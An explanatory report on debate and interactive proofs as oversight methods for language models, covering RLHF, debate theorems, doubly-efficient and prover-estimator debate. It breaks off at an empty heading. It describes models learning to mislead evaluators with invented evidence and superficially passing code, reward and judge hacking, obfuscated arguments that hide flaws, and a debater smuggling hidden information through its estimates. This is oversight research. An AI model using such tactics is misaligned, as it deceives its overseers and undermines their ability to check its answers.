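# Debate and interactive proofs as ways to make language models' answers more accurate

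## What is debate between models, and what counts as a more accurate answer?

In artificial intelligence research, debate is a procedure in which two AI models argue over the answer to a question before a judge, who decides which is right. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually knows less than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to grade unaided. The idea borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, a part of computer science that studies how a weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger party it has no reason to trust.

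### Training on a grader's approval

A language model is first trained to continue text, which on its own makes it a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with only this training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

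Developers therefore train the model further, and for years the best-known method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first teach the model to follow instructions. Then people compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

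In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model grades answers in place of people. The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on "constitutional AI", in which a model uses a written list of principles to pick the better of two answers. Much of the appeal is the low price. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased. Bias is worse for training because noise averages out over many examples, whereas the model being trained can learn a consistent error.

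Where a program can check the result (a sum with a known answer, or code with a good set of tests), developers can reward correctness directly. Everywhere else, the reward measures only what the grader approves of. This matters little if the grader can tell right from wrong, but if it can't, a wrong answer that looks right earns as much as a right one, and training doesn't favor the truth. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model learns to score well with the grader without doing the task any better. Some use the term more strictly; *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, applies it only to cases where raising the imperfect score makes the real goal suffer. This report uses the term judge hacking when the grader is a judge.

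Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that, under fairly ordinary conditions, RLHF can make models' output more convincing without making it much more accurate. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the output, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 for the answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators also approved wrong output more often than before, by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. The models had learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to write code that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try.

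Those were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the evaluators were under time pressure, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism still exists, though. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model against an AI judge. The score from that judge rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

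### Checking a stronger party

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes only a couple of minutes. The checker just looks for repeated digits in each row, column and box, so even someone who could never have solved the puzzle can do it.

In an interactive proof, the strong party that makes a claim is the prover and the weak party that checks it is the verifier. A good procedure has two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted: whoever holds a correct grid can show it. Soundness means that no prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. (The exception is there because many procedures rely on random questions, and a cheat may get lucky.)

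Suppose now that the prover claims the puzzle has exactly one solution. Showing the verifier a completed grid no longer proves the claim, because the verifier can't see that every other grid fails. A second strong party can help if it gains by proving the prover wrong. If this opponent produces another solution, the verifier can confirm in two minutes that the claim is false. If it doesn't, the verifier accepts the claim. Accepting makes sense only if the opponent would have found a second solution had one existed, and debate relies on this kind of assumption throughout.

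*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the two properties for this competitive setting. Prover A argues that the verifier should accept a claim, and prover B argues against accepting it. The definitions use two numbers, *c* and *s*, with *c* > ½ > *s*.

- Completeness: if the claim is true and A plays honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least *c*, whatever B does.
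- Soundness: if the claim is false and B plays honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever A does.

Running the procedure several times and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*. Each line of the definition assumes one honest player. If both players are dishonest, the definition guarantees nothing, so a training method based on it has to produce an honest player.

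### The 2018 proposal

In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, with instructions to reward, roughly, whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Over many rounds, training makes both copies more likely to make winning moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing itself. Because human time is expensive, a reward model can learn to imitate the judge and decide most of the games.

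The debaters choose their own answers, so they may give the same one, and neither has to defend something false. Many later experiments do assign sides, which changes what they measure. After training, the model can give users its opening answer without a debate. The hope is that a model trained this way gives opening answers that would have held up against an opponent's criticism.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the point where they think the other is weakest, so the judge sees a single line of argument instead of a full list of reasons for each place. A debater who abandons that line ("Wait, no...Hawaii!")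 loses. A short debate can therefore in principle settle a question whose full justification would be too long to read. In theory, with perfect play, debate can settle questions far beyond those a judge could settle by only reading answers.

Debate depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who opens with a falsehood will probably lose to an equally capable opponent with a reason to look for the flaw, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Ordinary RLHF has no such opponent, so the grader has to catch a plausible wrong answer without help.

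Irving and colleagues treat the bet as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and they raise some doubts themselves. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already like its conclusion, so it may be very hard to talk a judge out of a lie that fits their beliefs. Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, where the judge doesn't know most of the words. The debate must then continue until it reaches something the judge understands, which may not happen within the limit.

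### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate worth judging, so "AI safety via debate" tested the game on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of an image, trained beforehand on pixels drawn at random from the digit's strokes. The two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one of its choosing. Each named its digit at the start, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the debater whose digit the judge rated higher won. A debater could choose pixels to mislead the judge, but it could not lie about what a pixel showed.

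| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar names its digit first | Honest debater wins, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

These gains are large, even though the liar played all nine false digits for every image and won if any of them succeeded. The last column shows how much accuracy depends on making the liar commit to a digit. Once the liar has claimed that a 5 is an 8, the honest player can pick the pixels that best distinguish that 5 from an 8. A liar that hasn't committed can adapt during the game, and wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so the honest player couldn't point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

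The experiment is weak evidence for debate as a training method. The debaters were a search program that learned nothing. It tried 10,000 continuations for each move with full access to the judge, and the honest debater was chosen in advance. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they saw more, whereas debate is proposed for hard cases where the debaters reason better. The result does support the narrower claim that a weak judge can do much better with true evidence picked by two well-informed opponents than with the same amount of evidence picked at random.

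### Two baselines

Random evidence is a low bar. Later work mostly uses two others.

One baseline is direct judging, in which the judge sees no arguments and either answers the question alone or marks a proposed answer right or wrong. If the judge is no more accurate with a debate than without one, the arguments haven't helped.

The other is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates what the opponent contributes. Most users are already in this situation when they decide whether to accept one chatbot's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe two versions of consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. This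 imitates the worst case of RLHF, where feedback can't separate right from wrong. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, so beating assigned consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than beating open consultancy or direct judging.

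The 2018 experiment did not test consultancy, but a 2026 rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, does. Its judge receives 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the tests cover three image collections in two versions each. With a judge trained on random cells and then frozen, as in 2018, the debaters' answers were more accurate than the consultant's in all six tests, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But averaging the frozen judge's output over every possible choice of cells, with no debaters or consultant, did about as well as debate. Even at its best setting, debate beat this average by no more than 2.9 points.

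Debate's advantage over consultancy also disappeared once the judge could learn from the evidence that the agents actually showed it. On MNIST, with a judge that also saw the claimed digit, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. The opponent had probably helped mainly by steering the game away from unusual combinations of cells that fool an untrained judge. These experiments used small image classifiers, so they can't show whether the same would hold for language, where arguments supply some of the reasoning that the judge would otherwise have to do.

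### Three things called accuracy

In the rerun, two measures of success also differed widely under one set of rules, where the judge couldn't see the debaters' claims. The first debater named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but the judge, going by the evidence, was right only 58.4% of the time. Both debaters were free to name a digit, and they often named the same one. When they did, neither had anything to gain from revealing an informative cell, so the judge saw what were effectively random cells.

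It matters which kind of accuracy a paper reports. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict is right. *Answer accuracy* is how often the model's answer is right, regardless of the verdict. For a training method, the relevant figure is answer accuracy after training, when the model answers alone. A third kind is the accuracy of an answer that several models reach by discussing the question at the time of use, usually ending in a vote. Many papers also call this discussion "debate", but it typically has no judge and doesn't train the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly distinguishes it from debate before a judge.

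The invented figures below, out of 100 questions, show how the three can move separately.

| | Before training | After training run A | After training run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 80 | 65 | 90 |
| Answer accuracy, model alone | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Accuracy after three copies discuss and vote | 68 | 66 | 68 |

In run A the model gets better at answering the questions, but its critic gets better at persuading the judge to reject correct answers. The judge now rejects 30 of the 75 right answers and accepts 5 of the 25 wrong ones, so 35 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. The same persuasiveness hurts the discussion, where the copies persuade one another to abandon answers that each would have got right alone. In run B the judge catches far more mistakes, but the model keeps making them. A paper that measured only judge accuracy would report run B as the success, even though a user would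 much rather have the model from run A.

Judge accuracy still matters because the judge's verdicts are the training signal, but it can make a judge look better than it is. If an open consultant is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the judge always agrees with it, judge accuracy is 80%, but every answer gets the same reward, so the model can learn nothing from the rewards. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues instead use a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right answers and wrong ones. They also consider accepting a wrong answer worse for training than rejecting a right one, because the first rewards flawed reasoning while the second only withholds a reward.

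Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the user should get at the end. Once the models are trained, Irving and colleagues would stop the debate after the opening answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the debate running, without human feedback, and trust the first model's output only if its opponent points out no flaw. Some questions would then have no trusted answer, and an accuracy figure means little unless readers know how those questions were counted.

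## What do the theorems about debate guarantee?

The theorems about debate describe an idealized game with exact rules. Most guarantee that, for every problem in some class, there are rules under which the honest debater can win, whatever its opponent does. The larger the class, the more questions debate can settle. Stating the results requires a few terms from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need.

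### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. For an input of *n* bits, *n*² or 5*n*³ steps is polynomial, while 2ⁿ is exponential. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number. Theorists usually treat polynomial problems as feasible, although *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is also polynomial and far too many to run in practice.

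Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a completed sudoku grid obeys the rules.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether a sudoku of any size has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is a certificate.
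- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Who wins a board game under perfect play is in PSPACE if the game has a reasonable turn limit. The algorithm tries every line of play in turn and reuses the same memory.

P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE, since an algorithm with little memory and unlimited time can try every possible certificate. Most complexity theorists believe that the three classes differ. If the classes were the same, debate would add much less to what a judge can do alone.

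### From one certificate to a debate

A judge who only reads a model's answer can settle claims in NP, which have the form "there is an *x* that the judge accepts". The model supplies the certificate *x* and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to produce answers that its grader could never have found, as long as the grader recognizes a good one.

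The earlier example, a claim that a sudoku has exactly one solution, has a different form: there is a grid *x* such that, for every other grid *y*, *x* obeys the rules and *y* breaks them. One debater chooses *x*, and the other then chooses *y*. The claim is true exactly when the first debater can choose an *x* that meets this condition whatever *y* the second chooses.

Longer debates extend the pattern to "there is a move such that for every reply there is a counter-reply such that...", and each added move can allow the same judge to decide harder problems.

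| Moves | Form of the claim | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge decides alone | P |
| 1 | There is an *x* | NP |
| 2 | There is an *x* such that for every *y* | Σ₂P, which contains NP |
| Polynomially many | There is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z*, and so on | PSPACE |

The last row is the 2018 theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate with polynomially many moves, played optimally, gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula that alternates "there is" and "for every". One debater makes the "there is" choices, the other makes the "for every" choices, and the judge evaluates the formula that remains. Conversely, an algorithm with polynomial memory can play through every possible debate, so debate under these rules decides exactly the problems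 in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count them. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points out a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Apart from that test, the judge has only added and subtracted. If Alice had given the right total, she could have defended every split.

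Bob can name the wrong half only because he knows the true counts. If the range covers all 300-bit numbers, the debate still takes only about 300 rounds, but counting would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite. Their theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and they don't expect any practical learning algorithm to handle all of PSPACE. They conclude from the analogy that a weak judge need not, in principle, be what limits a model's training.

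The theorem also connects the judge's accuracy to the accuracy of the model's answers. If Bob plays perfectly, Alice can win only by opening with a true answer, so a model trained to play optimally would open with a true answer whenever it could. The theorem does not imply that training will produce optimal play.

### Human judgment as a black box

So far the judge has been an algorithm that anyone can inspect. But many real questions depend on judgments that nobody knows how to write as an algorithm, such as whether a contract clause is fair or a study has a serious flaw. Theorists represent these judgments with an oracle, which answers any yes-or-no question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can also stand for a search engine or a sensor.

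A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when all the parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A theorem that doesn't relativize may fail when the computation depends on people's opinions, so it is a poor basis for overseeing AI with human judgment.

The main theoretical reason for having two debaters is that the corresponding proof for one prover depends on turning logic into arithmetic. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. This theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Using one prover has the advantage that nobody has to assume an honest opponent. In Shamir's proof, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which give the usual results when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. The verifier then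 tests the prover at random values, such as *x* = 7 and *y* = 12, where a cheating prover is very unlikely to stay consistent.

This method fails when the computation can query an oracle, such as a person's judgment. Let *x* record whether a lease allows subletting. A person can say whether the lease is fair with subletting (*x* = 1) or without it (*x* = 0), but the method also needs answers at values such as *x* = 7, where the question has no meaning. A different proof can't make the theorem hold for oracles in general, because Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. With those oracles, a single prover can't even handle every claim that something has no certificate, such as the claim that a puzzle has no second solution. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa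 and Guan (2024) found a related impossibility for short proofs about computations that query a random oracle, which holds even if the prover and verifier interact and the proof only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power.

Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are fair, and a prover claims that they are, but one is unfair. A verifier that asks a person about ten clauses at random will find the unfair one 1% of the time, and the prover has no reason to help. To be certain of finding it, the verifier has to ask about all 1,000. If an opponent has spotted the unfair clause and names it, the verifier needs to ask only about that one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) makes single-prover protocols work with oracles, but only by ruling out cases like this one or by assuming that the oracle has a simple algebraic structure.

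The debate theorem relativizes, meaning it still holds when the judge can consult an oracle, with almost no extra work. The judge runs an algorithm on what the debaters wrote and asks a human for an opinion whenever the algorithm needs one. The human is the oracle, and the proof doesn't depend on how the oracle reaches its answers.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Under the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need to do an exponential amount of work, which no real model could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the work is feasible for both the honest debater and the verifier.

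Suppose someone could solve a task in a long chain of *T* steps, each either a mechanical operation or a human judgment. Debater A claims that the result is "yes", and debater B disputes it.

1. A writes out the whole chain. Where a step calls for human judgment, A predicts what a person would say.
2. B points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and the earlier ones it depends on. If the step involves a judgment, the verifier asks a person. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it isn't.

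If the true result is "yes", A can write the correct chain, and B can't name any step that fails the check. If the true result is "no", a chain that ends in "yes" must contain a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. B finds that step by running the computation itself and looking for the first place where A's chain differs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, where *T* is the work of solving the task, so it grows only slightly faster than *T* itself. This version of debate needs at most one human judgment, however many steps the chain has.

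Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to legal drafting. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage of a contract matters, but no developer can pay lawyers to read every contract that a model drafts during training. With the protocol, a lawyer would read only the disputed passage. The debaters would have to predict the answers to all the other questions of judgment from what they have learned about people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may overestimate the models' abilities.

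The protocol also requires A to keep to one chain of reasoning. If A answered questions about its steps one at a time, it could change its account of the other steps once it saw which one was under attack. Cross-examination prevents this by letting each side question separate copies of its opponent, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues suggested in *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. A copy that hasn't seen the dispute has no information about which answer would help its side, so a liar's copies are likely to contradict one another. This is easy to do with language models, because one can run the same model again without the earlier messages.

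Debate can work without cross-examination. A states what the computation's memory should contain halfway through, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left, much as Alice and Bob did with the primes. The human still answers only a constant number of questions, but the verifier has to read a full snapshot of the memory in each round, and those snapshots can be large.

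People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle's answers are random. For each judgment, A now states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then jointly draw a random number that neither can control, and this determines which answer the chain continues with. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in that study. If B objects, the verifier asks human raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

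This version guarantees that an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 when the claim is true, and that any A wins against an honest B with probability at most 2/5 when it is false. As before, repetition widens the gap. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the computation is to those judgments. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The number of judgments is therefore constant only if *K* doesn't grow with the length of the chain.

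Even then the constant can be huge. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol has the verifier sample the disputed judgment about 20 million times. Those numbers serve the proof, and a practical version could presumably accept a weaker guarantee for far fewer samples. Still, "a constant number of human judgments" describes how the cost grows, and nobody should read it as a budget. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized this theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof.)

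Both versions also have a more basic requirement that someone can write out the whole chain and that a person can, at least in principle, check every step. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that an AI's reasoning might not break down into such steps. It replies that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and that on a common assumption in computer science, any computation can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A version that people can check should therefore exist.

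Even a polynomial slowdown can make debate impractical. If the model needs *t* steps and the version for humans needs *t*¹⁰⁰, the human version will be too long to write out. In practice, a model may answer from a rule of thumb learned from its entire training data, and a full justification might be as long as the data. Debating the model's short version and expanding only the disputed step would avoid this length, but it allows obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater spreads a falsehood over so many plausible steps that neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw.

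### How much the judge has to read

Even one human judgment could take a long time if the judge first had to read a million steps to understand the dispute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge must read by defining a problem's *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits, from the transcript and the input together, that a verifier must read to reach the right verdict every time.

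The basic bound applies to problems that a circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. For these problems, the verifier never needs to read more than log₂(size) + 3 bits, where the size is the number of gates in the circuit.

A circuit has 1,024 gates, numbered 0 to 1,023. Alice claims its final output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

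1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, 1,024 bits in all.
2. Bob writes the number of a gate whose value he disputes. Ten bits are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Say he writes 1010111100, which is 700.
3. The verifier reads Bob's ten bits. Everyone knows the circuit's layout, so the verifier can look up that gate 700 is an AND gate and which two gates feed it.
4. The verifier reads three of Alice's bits: her value for gate 700 and her values for its two inputs. If she wrote 0 for the gate and 1 for both inputs, she has made a mistake and Bob wins.

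That makes 10 + 3 = 13 bits. An honest Alice is safe because every gate she wrote down agrees with its inputs. If she is lying, she has to put an error somewhere to make the final output 0, because if she leaves it at 1, Bob points to the output gate. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to the total, so a circuit with about a million gates needs only 23 bits.

The main theorem applies the same method to the judge. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, a circuit of polynomial size can compute the judge's decision. Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can point to a faulty gate. The judge then reads only log *n* bits, up to a constant factor, where *n* is the length of the input. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which the judge reads this few bits. The exact class of problems with such debates is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE where the algorithm also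 receives one fixed piece of advice of polynomial length for each input length.

The converse rests on a counting argument. A verifier that reads *ℓ* bits of the transcript, choosing each one based on the bits it has already read, can read at most 2^*ℓ* different positions across all possible debates. When *ℓ* is proportional to log *n*, 2^*ℓ* is polynomial in *n*. One can therefore shorten the transcript to polynomial length and write the verifier's whole behavior as a lookup table, which becomes the advice.

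The same count gives a lower limit on the number of reads. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least log₂ *n* reads, or about 20 for a million bits. Choosing at random where to look saves at most three reads if the verifier may err no more than a third of the time. It is hard to show that any ordinary problem needs many more reads than this minimum. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 reads would imply that circuits solving it need at least 8*n* gates, and the best bound of this kind that the paper cites is about 5*n*.

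These results don't translate directly into hours of human work. The judge uses the 13 bits to locate and check a gate in a circuit that everyone knows in advance, whereas a person judging a real argument has to understand what the disputed step means. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and there is no human oracle. The paper leaves open whether the logarithmic scaling holds with limited debaters or human judgments, and whether anything similar occurs in debates between language models. The results do make it less likely that debate would fail because transcripts are too long. Getting the judge to assess a single step reliably looks like the harder problem.

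### What the theorems take for granted

The guarantees cover only the debate's verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine the version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgments, where A's probabilities need only be approximately right. A can therefore alter its estimates slightly to convey unrelated information without noticeably reducing its chance of winning. Each round may carry very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for persistent discrepancies over a window of rounds, which reduces the information A can convey but doesn't eliminate it.

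Treating human judgment as a black box keeps the theorems general, but it prevents a protocol from exploiting any regularity in how people judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for problems whose conclusions are stable, meaning that a few wrong supporting claims don't overturn them, and proves that no protocol restricted to black-box questions can do substantially better on the same problems. Further progress would require assuming something about the judge.

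Even for the verdict, the theorems hold only under three conditions.

- The honest debater must be good enough. The 2018 theorem and the results on query complexity assume optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues list equal ability among debate's assumptions, but doubly-efficient debate asks for less: the liar may be far stronger, as long as the honest side can carry out the computation and predict the human judgments in it. None of the theorems explains how to train such a debater.
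- The judge must be right about single steps, because the whole verdict can depend on one of them. Suppose an honest A writes 10,000 correct steps and the judge would wrongly reject one correct step in a thousand. About ten of A's steps are then vulnerable, and B needs to find only one. A lying A can likewise put its false step where the judge is likely to miss it. The version with random judgments allows for disagreement among people, but not for a question that most of them get wrong.
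- The reward must be zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss. When judgments are random, A's result stands unless B objects, so B has to profit from objecting to a false one. If training rewarded the two debaters for agreeing, B could stay silent and both would score well with a wrong answer.

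## Can a dishonest debater hide a flaw that its opponent cannot find?

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater can always find a false step because it has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often use this limit to hide a flaw from its opponent.

### Debates between people about physics

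Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems. They picked judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be too hard for the judges to solve alone. At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions, using ambiguous words and later changing their meaning, and making true statements that gave a false impression. Barnes and Christiano added rules to counter each tactic, including cross-examination.

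The new rules didn't stop one tactic, the obfuscated argument. Nearly every step was true, and neither side knew which one was false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Both debaters know that it isn't prime, because a fast test can show this without finding any factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, and claims that it has no prime factor below some well-chosen number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these two claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably say which one would know roughly where a factor lies, and could factor the number by repeating the process. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two, and the honest debater faces the same problem again.

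The trick also works outside number theory. Suppose a debater must defend a false conclusion, F, and a coin has landed under a cup where nobody can see it. The debater makes two claims:

1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, then F is true.

Together, the two claims imply F. If the coin shows heads, only claim 2 is false, and if it shows tails, only claim 1 is false. Anyone who hasn't seen the coin can only guess which. In a real debate, a relevant-sounding subclaim with about an even chance of being true would replace the coin. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, and after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 claims is false.

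### Why a missing flaw proves little

An opponent's silence is good evidence that an argument is sound only if the opponent would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is as likely to be flawed as not, and the opponent finds the flaw in 5% of flawed arguments. If the opponent reports no flaw, the chance that the argument is flawed falls from 50% to about 49%.

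The judge also cannot safely reject every long argument that the opponent distrusts, because a dishonest debater facing a true argument can also say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest side can say this about the proof that the primality test works. Barnes and Christiano think the honest side would survive this attack, because it could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. They found no similar way to tell the two sides apart on the physics questions. Honest arguments there were also long, and two of them already had around 30 steps each with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favor the honest side on it, which is probably too much to expect.

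Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments where checking random steps would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were flawed. Polynomial-time debaters could then settle only the problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers and occasionally err. The 2018 theorem had put debate's reach at PSPACE, a much larger class.

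They didn't report how often the tactic won, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their debates therefore show that people can build obfuscated arguments about ordinary questions, but not how common the problem would be. Researchers still took the problem seriously five years later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 outline from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety case would need.

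### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making a debater write out every step, which is impractical for very long arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) lets the debaters split claims as before, but the opponent only has to give sensible probabilities instead of finding the false claim. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original theorem and changed some of the rules. The description below follows the revised version but leaves out some random draws that don't affect the average rewards.

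1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, in proportion to the probability that Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they depend on one another, for example that exactly one of them is false.
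4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction that Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. Once the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the last one. Alice gains or loses the difference between the person's verdict and Bob's figure, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

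Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, and ρ determines how fragile Alice's argument may be.

Suppose Alice is lying. She splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely, so each subclaim gets 99%. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If she then picks a subclaim and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare Bob to a programmer reviewing one giant function that is probably full of bugs, even if nobody can say exactly where.

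The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can give probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. The construction starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test built from Alice's strategy can tell his probabilities from the truth, the construction adjusts them. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. The resulting Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided that each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his size contains the factor 2³*^q^*, where *q* is the number of subclaims, and with ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. Nobody can carry out the construction, because it uses the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not whether training would produce one.

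### Stability

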